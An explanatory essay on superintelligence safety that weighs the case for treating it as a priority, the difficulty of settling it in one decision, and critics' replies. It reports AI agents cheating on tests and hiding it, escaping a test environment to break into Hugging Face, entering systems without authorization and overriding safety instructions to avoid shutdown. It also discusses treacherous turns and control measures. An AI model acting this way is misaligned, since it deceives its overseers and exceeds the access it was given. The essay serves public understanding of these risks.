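# Superintelligence safety as a long-term challenge: the case for priority and why one decision may not settle it

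## What superintelligence is and what the two claims say

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built it yet. These tasks include science, engineering, strategy and social skill, so a machine that excels at only one of them does not qualify. AlphaZero, a Google program, taught itself the board game Go in 2017 and surpassed the best human players within hours, but it could do nothing outside board games. Researchers use a lower threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which must do at least as well as people at most or all intellectual tasks. A system could meet either definition without having consciousness, a body or ill will.

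People who worry about superintelligence often make two claims together. The first is that making it safe is among humanity's central challenges this century. The second is that governing it will take long deliberation among many parties, and that no single summit, treaty or breakthrough will be enough. The claims are separate, and some of the best arguments for one are hard to reconcile with the other.

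### Basic terms

In the AI industry, "superintelligence", written as one word, usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. But in September 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, pointed out that the order keeps the old legal definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. Even a spam filter meets this definition. California's governor told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

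That usual meaning doesn't specify how a machine might exceed people. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge distinguished two cases. A "weakly superhuman" mind thinks much as a person does, only faster. If it were confined and ran at a million times human speed, it would have about 19,000 years to think of a way out for every week that passed for its keepers. A "strongly superhuman" mind also thinks better. To illustrate the difference, Vinge suggested that a dog's mind might run at high speed for a thousand years without producing one human insight.

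Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Failures can look mundane. In 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave some of its AI agents (systems that independently take actions on a computer) test tasks that no one could complete honestly, and some of the agents cheated and tried to hide it. Alignment alone does not make a system safe, because a model perfectly aligned with a user who wants a deadly virus would help make it. Superintelligence safety is the broader technical and institutional work of preventing superintelligence from causing catastrophe.

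An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a hundred million people would be horrific, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be one even if nobody died. The tyranny is also an example of lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes practically impossible to reverse. Lock-in can also preserve moral mistakes. If a slave-owning society had possessed machines that could enforce its values forever, slavery might never have been abolished. Some forms of lock-in would be welcome, such as a safeguard that permanently prevented nuclear war.

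Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research. It can happen without leading to an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in capability. Whether it leads to one depends on how long each round of research takes. If the first round takes a year and every later round takes half as long as the one before, ten rounds fit into two years. If every round takes a year, ten rounds take ten years, and they take longer still if discoveries get harder faster than the AI researchers get better.

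Governance means the laws, agreements, institutions and norms that decide how people build and use AI. Much of it has no legal force. On September 29, 2026, the heads of six companies signed a White House accord calling for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight of frontier models, the most capable models at any given time ("frontier AI" covers those models and the companies that build them). The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Stricter proposals usually rely on capability thresholds and verification. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, or a proxy such as computing power, at which stricter rules begin. For instance, a law might require outside testing of any model that can break into a company network unaided. Verification is how parties to an agreement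 check that the others are keeping it, for example by having inspectors count the chips in a data center.

Finally, deliberation is decision-making in which the parties exchange reasons and evidence and can revise their views. This excludes a vote without debate and a bargain in which each side trades for what it wanted at the start.

### The two claims

1. Making superintelligence safe is among humanity's central challenges this century.
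2. Governing superintelligence takes long deliberation among many parties, and no single summit, treaty or technical breakthrough will be enough.

Proposition 1, the priority claim, is that the danger from superintelligence deserves attention and money on the scale that societies give to their gravest threats. It holds only if superintelligence is a realistic possibility within the century. It is not a claim that catastrophe is likely or that superintelligence outranks every other problem.

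Proposition 2, the deliberation claim, has two parts, and someone could accept one without the other. They might agree that no single event will be enough, but want a small expert agency with standing power to change the rules to do the rest. Governance would then continue, but with little deliberation and few parties involved.

A person can accept the priority claim without accepting the deliberation claim. An engineer may regard unsafe superintelligence as the worst danger of the century and believe that one good alignment method, once published, would end it. A campaigner may want an immediate ban and expect companies to build superintelligence during years of talks. Conversely, an official who thinks superintelligence is remote, and who worries more about fraud, bias and lost jobs, may still believe that AI, like aviation, will always need rule-making that involves many parties. Someone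 could also reject both claims, expecting AI to stay manageable and leaving safety to the companies. Trump supported leaving safety to the companies when he announced the accord, telling reporters that AI firms should police themselves, as Mascellino recorded.

The two claims are also in tension. One influential argument for priority rests on the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will later fall to a very low level and stay there. On that view, getting through the dangerous period safely is enormously valuable because a long and secure future follows. The case for continuing governance often assumes instead that the danger never goes away and so needs permanent management.

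### Where the priority claim came from

The fear that machines will take control is older than computers. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world, and Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, expected in 1951 that thinking machines would at some stage take control. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a way this could happen, starting from an "ultraintelligent machine", which he defined as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need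 ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Nearly the whole later debate is about that proviso, though at least one list of quotations, organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, leaves it out. The abstract of Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, begins with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." So in the paper that gave the priority claim its central mechanism, Good was arguing for building the machine soon. He also thought it more likely than not that one would be built in the twentieth century, which did not happen.

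Vinge took up the argument in 1993, at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, and complained that Good had not followed it to its most disturbing consequences. He argued that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He named human extinction as one possible outcome and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. But he proposed no program of governance. He thought that if such intelligence was possible it would be built, even if every government in the world feared it, because each step in automation offered advantages too large for competitors to forgo. He allowed only that people could still influence the starting conditions. He therefore rated the danger very high but expected neither a single event nor long deliberation to prevent it.

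The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the worry into a research agenda with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that once machines reach human level, superintelligence will probably follow surprisingly fast. Whatever final goal such a machine has, it will be helped by subgoals such as staying switched on, keeping its goal unchanged and acquiring resources. In Bostrom's example, a machine whose only goal is to settle a mathematical conjecture converts the Earth into computing hardware to do so. Bostrom concluded that a machine with those subgoals will resist correction, so people have to work out how to control a superintelligence before the first one exists. Reviewing the book in the magazine *Reason*, Ronald Bailey wrote that Bostrom had made a strong case for calling this the "essential task of our age", which amounts to the priority claim. *The Economist* found much of the book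 to be speculation built on plausible conjecture, though it thought the subject deserved hard thinking, and some of Bostrom's colleagues rated nuclear war the greater threat.

The claim reached the general public on May 30, 2023, in a single sentence. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", on a level with work against pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested a sentence instead of a longer letter so that more people could agree to it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as AI scientists at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The short statement does not mention superintelligence or propose any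 specific action. The accompanying *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* went a little further, saying that reducing the risk would "require global action" and an effort equal to the world's earlier effort against nuclear war. Critics replied that scientists should work on harms already known, and that AI companies benefit when the public overestimates how powerful their products are.

The term "superintelligence" returned to public debate in October 2025, when hundreds of public figures signed a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning research group. The letter called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. By the autumn of 2026, heads of government were signing milder statements. Leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A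 Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president published on September 21. The Paris Call followed in November, with the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Several AI companies signed the call, though Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported a French safety group's complaint that it lacks enforcement power. The September text warns of "serious risks to safety and security" from frontier models but mentions neither extinction nor superintelligence, so a government could sign it without accepting the priority claim in full.

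### Where AI stands at the end of 2026

The best models are not superintelligent, but they can already act in ways that their developers neither intended nor noticed in time. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI tested AI agents in an isolated software environment. Some found unexpected ways to communicate, coordinated, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI realized what had happened only afterward. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered other organizations' systems without authorization, and Meta has also reported a testing incident, according to Mascellino. In September, as the UN General Assembly opened, the UN-backed scientific panel on AI warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute. Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher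 at Anthropic, rates the risk from existing models as low, but he has said that AI could soon be able to improve itself and that his company is not close to knowing how to align a superintelligence. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has warned that superintelligence is coming soon, and Giella quoted him as finding it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement".

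### Four things a "single event" could mean

A single decisive event is one decision, agreement or act after which the problem would count as settled, even if some work continued. Smallpox no longer circulates, and although two laboratories still guard samples of the virus, few people would call it an open problem the way it was in 1950. People who argue over whether one event could settle the problem of superintelligence safety often have different events in mind.

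One is a technical solution, in which somebody discovers how to align a superintelligence. Good's docile machine is an example, since it would explain how to keep itself under control. To settle the matter, the method would have to work on machines far more capable than any its inventors could test it on, and every developer would have to use it, including the careless ones. Getting every developer to use it depends more on law and money than on science, so even a perfect method might not remove the need for governance.

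States could also agree to a treaty or ban. The prohibition proposed in the 2025 letter is an example, but it includes conditions for lifting it, so it would postpone a decision as much as make one. A ban in one country would have a narrower reach. The ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders urged Congress to pass in December 2026 could not by itself bind China. A treaty settles the problem only while the parties comply, and they need verification to know whether others are complying.

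A single actor could also take a decisive step without anyone else's consent. In the usual version, the first company or government to have a superintelligence uses it to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. This appeals to people who doubt that treaties hold. It might work because one actor would fix the future for everyone, but that is also why it alarms others. If that actor's values or its superintelligence were faulty, the result would be a bad lock-in.

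A summit is the weakest candidate. Leaders issue a declaration, which may start a treaty negotiation or found an institution, but the treaty or institution then has to reduce the danger. The deliberation claim is therefore close to trivial as a claim that no summit will be enough. It is far bolder as a claim about a technical breakthrough, because its defenders must then show that a working method of alignment would still leave the world in danger.

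## The case for giving superintelligence safety priority

The priority claim rests on six premises:

1. Someone may build superintelligence this century.
2. By default, it may not do what people intend.
3. It could overpower attempts to correct it.
4. The result could be irreversible.
5. Work done now can change the odds.
6. Too little of that work is going on.

The first four together determine how likely a catastrophe is, and the last two determine whether extra effort is worthwhile. A person could accept the first four and still reject the priority claim, perhaps because they think no research done today will apply to the machines of 2060.

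The probability of each premise is conditional on the earlier ones being true, so the probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each of the first four premises an 80% chance gets a 41% chance of catastrophe. At 50% each the result is about 6%, and at 10% each it is one in 10,000. Moderate disagreements about each premise can therefore lead to very different estimates of the risk.

The defenders of priority disagree about how strong the premises are. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, almost literally, provided that the builders use anything like current methods. Yoshua Bengio made a much more modest case in a 2024 essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He argued that nobody knows how to make such a machine behave as its developers intend,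 and that with so much at stake, people need very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about. His argument requires only that the premises listed above be possible.

### Building it

Computers already outdo people at many specialized tasks, and Bengio saw no scientific reason to think that human intelligence is the highest possible. He argued that the danger depends on a machine's abilities and goals, not on whether it is conscious or "truly" intelligent. A machine also wouldn't need every human ability to be dangerous. Matching the best AI researchers would be enough, since its owner could run hundreds of thousands of copies around the clock, and those copies might get from human-level AI to superintelligence within months.

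When Bengio wrote this, he thought AI still reasoned and planned worse than people. Two years later, in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) wrote that recursive self-improvement had been abstract and futuristic until recently, but that frontier AI's skill at programming, mathematics and long stretches of work now makes it plausible. AI companies are starting to pursue it. Conitzer also argued that researchers lack even a clear framework for thinking about likely outcomes, so his paper supports the premise that superintelligence may come but gives little indication of how.

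*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies in July 2026, warns that capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories know about unpublished work, but they also have reasons to think highly of their own products.

Many researchers have been more skeptical. In a 2025 survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But they were judging one method, and they answered before the advances of 2026. The premise covers the whole century, so it could still be true if current methods failed completely and researchers found better ones by 2070.

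### Why it might not do as intended

Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If so, a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be wise and kind, though many people hope it would be. A brilliant chess player can be cruel, and a machine might lack even the instincts that restrain most cruel people. The thesis shows only that a superintelligence could have bad goals, so the argument also needs a reason to expect bad goals by default.

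Yudkowsky and Soares see a reason for concern in how companies make AI. Engineers don't write a modern model's behavior line by line. They run a process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and nobody can tell from the numbers what goals the model has, if any. They compare this with evolution, which favored ancestors who ate energy-rich food and so left people with a taste for sweetness. Once people had the technology, they invented sweeteners that contain no energy. Similarly, a model that scored well for helping people might end up pursuing something that merely went along with helping people during training. The difference would show only when the model had the power to get that thing without helping people.

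Bengio described another way an AI could fail, even if it tries to follow its instructions. People might give it a main goal and a safety rule in ordinary language. The AI can satisfy both if the goal is easy to reach under every reasonable reading of the rule, but if the goal is hard, it has to search for a reading that permits success, much as a company's lawyers look for ways to raise profits within the letter of the law. An AI that must win a contract without lying, for example, might mislead the client using only true statements. Legislators close legal loopholes after companies find them, but Bengio doubted that people would get many chances to do this with a superintelligence.

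There is direct evidence that current systems fail in these ways. The UN-backed scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, concluded in its 2026 preliminary report that "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". The panel also found, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw, that AI systems in laboratory tests had overridden their own safety instructions to avoid shutdown. The tests were contrived and the systems were far from superintelligent, but the results show that safety instructions alone don't guarantee compliance.

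A catastrophe could happen even if people knew how to control a superintelligence. Bengio pointed out that they would still lack institutions to stop a government or company from using it to dominate everyone else. Better alignment could even make this danger worse, by giving a dictator a system that follows orders more reliably.

### Losing control for good

People usually correct a faulty machine by switching it off, but Bostrom's argument about subgoals gives a reason to expect a superintelligence to resist this. He also described a "treacherous turn". While a machine with the wrong goal is still weak, it has reason to behave well, because people would otherwise retrain or delete it. It has reason to misbehave only once people can no longer stop it. If Bostrom is right, years of good behavior would be weak evidence of safety, because an unsafe machine that was still weak would behave like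 a safe one.

An AI that resisted human control would not necessarily win, but Bengio argued that negotiated deals hold only when neither side can be confident of defeating the other. He compared humanity's position with that of the peoples of the Americas facing European invaders with far superior technology. The AI might use methods such as persuasion, deception and hacking. It would depend on people for physical work at first, but he thought an AI able to control robots might no longer need them.

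One version of this could happen without a war. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) on a personal essay about "self-sovereign" agents by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. These agents would earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, forming something like autonomous corporations. There would be no single machine to switch off, and some of the people selling the agents electricity and computing power might not want to cut them off.

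Even a complete loss of control might be temporary. If a rogue system ran a country's power grid for a month and engineers then removed it, the damage could be terrible, but people would recover and learn from it. A loss of control is irreversible only if nobody survives or the system can prevent every later attempt to regain control. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano said in September 2026 that he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

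If a superintelligence disaster could leave no one alive, safety work can't wait for the first one. Aviation became safe largely because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers changed their designs, but that method requires people to survive and make the changes.

### What the Hugging Face incident adds

Most of the evidence for the premises about disobedience and loss of control came from theory or laboratory tests until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). They used an internal tool that its designers had not meant for communication between agents, and some agents chose to "sacrifice" themselves for the group. Their activity also reached one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Axios reported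 that OpenAI afterward paused parts of its frontier-model development.

The UN panel devoted its first thematic brief to the incident. It has 40 members, whom the UN General Assembly appoints but who serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve its findings. In the announcement, the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio listed three conditions that researchers had long thought could lead to loss of control:

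- a misaligned goal
- the capability to pursue it
- an environment that allows it

He said all three had come together in a real system. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

The panel offered two explanations for what went wrong. Its default interpretation is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. If that were the only cause, the remedy would be well understood, and the incident would add little to the case for priority. The panel's graver concern is that present training methods can produce agents that develop their own goals, deliberately break safety rules and hide what they are doing. In that case, better security would give developers more time but would not remove the cause. Both explanations could be true, and a misaligned agent does more damage where security is poor.

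The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat its uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. The incident seems to call for the same caution. It strongly supports the premise that AI may not do what people intend, because the agents acted against instructions and concealed it. It gives some support to the premise that AI may overpower attempts to correct it, since the agents got past safeguards, although people did stop them. It provides almost no evidence about irreversibility, because OpenAI and Hugging Face both recovered.

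### Estimates of the danger

The most widely cited estimate from a philosopher is Toby Ord's. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next century at 1 in 10. He put the total for all existential risks at 1 in 6, so he rated unaligned AI a greater risk than all the others combined. He gave engineered pandemics about 1 in 30 and nuclear war about 1 in 1,000. These are considered judgments, and Ord did not present them as measurements. There are no known cases of civilizations developing superintelligence from which to calculate a survival rate.

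Surveys suggest that such worries are not unusual among AI researchers. The research group AI Impacts has polled published machine-learning researchers several times since 2016. In 2022, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as human extinction, according to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023). The 2023 round surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. Of these, 1,321 answered a version of the question that asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5%, and their mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high probabilities. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports these figures alongside its own survey.

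In 2023, 68% of these researchers thought that good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking the question this way encourages alarm. The surveyors acknowledge that wording matters. Depending on the version of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The surveyors explained in their reply, AI Impacts' *FAQ*, that they keep every version for this reason. They also compared the demographics of respondents and non-respondents, which helps show whether the sample is representative. Neither step can show that AI researchers are good at forecasting.

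The estimate depends at least as much on who is asked. Audience members at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a similar question before the talks began. Their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most, and the question's wording and date also differed.

Professional forecasters have been less worried. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of predicting world events) gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the AI experts who took part gave 3%. The two groups' estimates barely converged after weeks of exchanging arguments. Individual answers ranged from less than one in a million to more than one in three.

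All these polls predate the incidents of 2026, and the newer evidence is harder to convert into a probability. In a University College London survey of more than 4,200 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9% saw more risks than benefits (Tech Brew, 2025). By November 2026, more than half of the researchers in another survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). These results don't show by themselves that opinion has changed, because the surveys asked different questions and someone can think AI is beneficial on balance but still want it to arrive more slowly.

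Some individual researchers now give much higher figures. The notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) list three. Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, with no stated time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these estimates would be a mistake because they cover different periods and conditions, and because researchers who announce an estimate during a public alarm are unlikely to be typical.

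The danger is hard to dismiss as a fringe concern, because the median AI researcher gave it a higher probability than any regulator would accept for the failure of a bridge or an airliner. However, the evidence doesn't establish a precise probability.

### Counting only people now alive

Many defenders of priority, including Ord, give great weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent, but the argument can also be made by counting only the about 8 billion people alive today. A 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War. At Ord's estimate of 1 in 10, the figure is 800 million.

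Such totals say how bad the problem is. They don't say what an extra year of work on it is worth, which depends on how far the work moves the probability. Reducing the risk by 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000, is worth 800,000 expected lives whether the risk starts at 1% or 10%:

| Risk of extinction without the work | Risk with the work | Expected lives saved |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
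| 10% | 9.99% | 800,000 |
| 1% | 0.99% | 800,000 |
| 1% | 0.9% | 8,000,000 |
| 0.005% | 0% | 400,000 |

The value of safety research depends on how much it can reduce the risk of doom. Someone who puts that risk at 1% may have an excellent reason to fund the research, while someone who puts it at 50% but thinks it is unavoidable has none. The starting probability matters mainly because it limits how much risk can be removed, which is why the last row of the table stops at 400,000 even though the work there succeeds completely.

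Even a small reduction in the risk of human extinction could justify large spending. If $1 billion reduced the risk by 0.01 percentage points, each expected life saved would cost $1,250. At $1 trillion, each would cost $1.25 million, still well below the $10 million or more at which the US Department of Transportation values preventing one death. Even if the US government counted only American lives, the same reduction would save about 34,000 expected lives, which at $10 million each would justify spending $340 billion.

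The figures above apply to a catastrophe that arrives within the next couple of decades. If it came in 2100, most people now alive would already have died of other causes, so a calculation limited to them should count far fewer deaths.

Delaying advanced AI could also mean losing lives it would have saved. Bengio argued that it may be worth finding a cure for cancer a bit later in exchange for controlling the risks. Whether he is right depends on how many people would die because of the delay and how much it would reduce the risk. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths. Postponing it by a year would then lead to 6 million more deaths, and the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by at least 0.075 percentage points to save as many lives in expectation. Safety research that postpones nothing doesn't have to meet this threshold,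 so the case for more of it is easier to make than the case for a pause, although a pause might reduce the risk by much more.

### What more effort could buy

The case now depends entirely on whether work can change the probability by even 0.01 percentage points, and no experiment can measure that. The best anyone can do is identify how the work might help and consider by how much.

Safety work could begin with any of the three conditions for loss of control, because removing one might be enough to prevent it. Better training could prevent the misaligned goal, developers could withhold dangerous capabilities, and tighter security could change the environment. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) covers research on monitoring and controlling highly capable systems, along with ways for society to respond to incidents. Its companion report on AI agents recommends,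 among other principles, two that apply directly to what happened at OpenAI. Least privilege gives an agent only the access its task requires, and interruptibility lets people stop it midway.

Incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards have a good record in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. The UN Scientific Panel on AI pointed to these examples but warned that such methods might not be enough, since nobody knows whether today's safeguards will work on agents that can understand them and plan around them. So there is good reason to think that safety work reduces accidents with present AI, but much weaker reason to think it would restrain a superintelligence.

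Yudkowsky and Soares go further and expect technical research to fail in the time available. They still want urgent political action to bring about an international halt to the construction of superintelligence. Bengio, who holds a milder position, wrote that if countries and companies could coordinate perfectly, they wouldn't strictly need to solve alignment, because they could refrain from dangerous experiments. Someone who doubts that alignment research will succeed can therefore still accept the fifth premise if they think work on laws or treaties could help.

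Low spending suggests that too little of this work may be going on. Ord estimated that humanity spends less than 0.001% of gross world product on efforts aimed specifically at reducing existential risk. World output was roughly $90 trillion when he wrote, so that was under $900 million a year for all existential risks combined, and AI's share was smaller still. The estimate predates the growth of safety teams at the AI companies. A current figure would be hard to calculate because much of the work serves two purposes. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so an accountant could reasonably count the cost as either safety or capabilities spending.

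Specific gaps are better evidence of neglect than a low share of spending, which wouldn't prove neglect if there were no useful projects for extra money to fund. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* said that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow frontier AI deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The UN panel found that safeguards are not advancing as fast as capabilities. Most of the 350 policy experts whom the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed in 2026 thought that AI governance was failing. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of national security practitioners, one respondent expected safety to keep taking second place to rapid development.

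Companies also have an economic incentive to neglect safety. Bengio compared AI risk to pollution because the company takes the profit while everyone shares the harm. Suppose a company could earn $10 billion by launching a model six months early, and that doing so raised the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. The expected death toll would be 800,000. The chief executive's own risk of death would rise by one in 10,000, which is about an American's risk of dying on the roads in a year. Many people would accept that for a share of $10 billion. An executive who wouldn't might still launch early if they expected a less careful rival to launch first.

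## The case against giving it priority

Some critics of the priority claim deny that a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, or that anyone could build one. Others accept that the danger may be real but would put other problems first. Rapid progress in AI mainly affects the first group's arguments, because a capable enough machine can disprove a prediction about what machines will never do. Progress can't settle how a legislator should weigh a possible catastrophe against present harms, such as biased software turning down job applicants.

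### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue that AI will transform society over decades, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

The case against priority starts from the delay between an invention and its effects. A new AI method changes little until somebody turns it into a product and organizations rearrange their work around it. Electric generators barely affected productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers first. Progress is also slow where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero mastered Go in hours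 by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because their makers couldn't let them learn from millions of real crashes.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they deny that capability has to turn into power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Operators can audit a system, monitor it, limit its access and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible robbed a shop, its owner would switch it off long before anyone trusted it with a power grid. A deceptive machine might pass early tests, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on like any other. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that controlling AI without aligning it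 doesn't "even seem particularly hard".

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements ruled out an impact. But astronomers took those measurements because they thought a 2% chance deserved attention. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want governments to fund more research on AI risks, but they oppose restricting powerful models to a few developers. Such a restriction might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power, which worries them more.

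By November 2026 they had restated their position with a third author. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, concede a good deal:

- Advanced AI is a transformative technology, and its capabilities will keep improving quickly.
- Highly capable models will remain widely available.
- Recursive self-improvement deserves serious study. (A year earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had said the field was nowhere close to it.)
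- Existing institutions need serious reform to cope.

They still deny that capability will set the pace of change. AI may find new drugs quickly, for instance, but clinical trials take years. They reject the idea that a superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles, which they attribute to both AI chief executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics. They therefore reject slowing AI down as the main way to keep society safe, and want more work on resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and recover. They also deny that AI agents can yet do open-ended research. In their first test results, from the summer of 2026, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote. The group plans to repeat the tests as models improve.

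*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI 2027 team's reply to the original essay, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that control can replace alignment, and that calling a risk speculative justifies setting it aside. AI 2027 is a scenario in which AI rapidly overtakes its makers.

Events since then expose two weaknesses in the normal-technology view. First, slow adoption protects hospitals and courts better than it protects AI companies, which can use their own tools immediately. Scribner (2026) reports in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* that, according to an OpenAI employee, the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI running experiments that people direct. Second, Narayanan and Kapoor expected risks to come mostly from deployment, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had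 adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that poor security let the agents out, and that limiting access is one of the remedies they propose.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also written that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, since they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly. That is true of their economic argument, because even if a company released a flawless AI surgeon tomorrow, hospitals would still need licenses, insurance and willing patients. A breakthrough could weaken their safety argument, however, because a monitor that catches today's agents might not catch better ones. They offered a useful test by predicting that AI will not meaningfully beat trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI became far better than people at persuasion, controlling it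 would be much harder than they suppose, because it could persuade its human overseers.

### Present harms and the companies' interests

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, then job losses, surveillance, inequality and the decline of the free press matter far more than a machine takeover. Many critics who have no theory of how technology spreads agree with that ranking. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes the editorial in order to dispute it.

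Some of these critics also suspect the motives behind the warnings. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* observes that the people predicting superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, noted that a report Anthropic had commissioned on how much AI was speeding up its research came out when the company was about to sell shares, aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors could take a forecast of an intelligence explosion as a promise of enormous profits, even though it may frighten the public.

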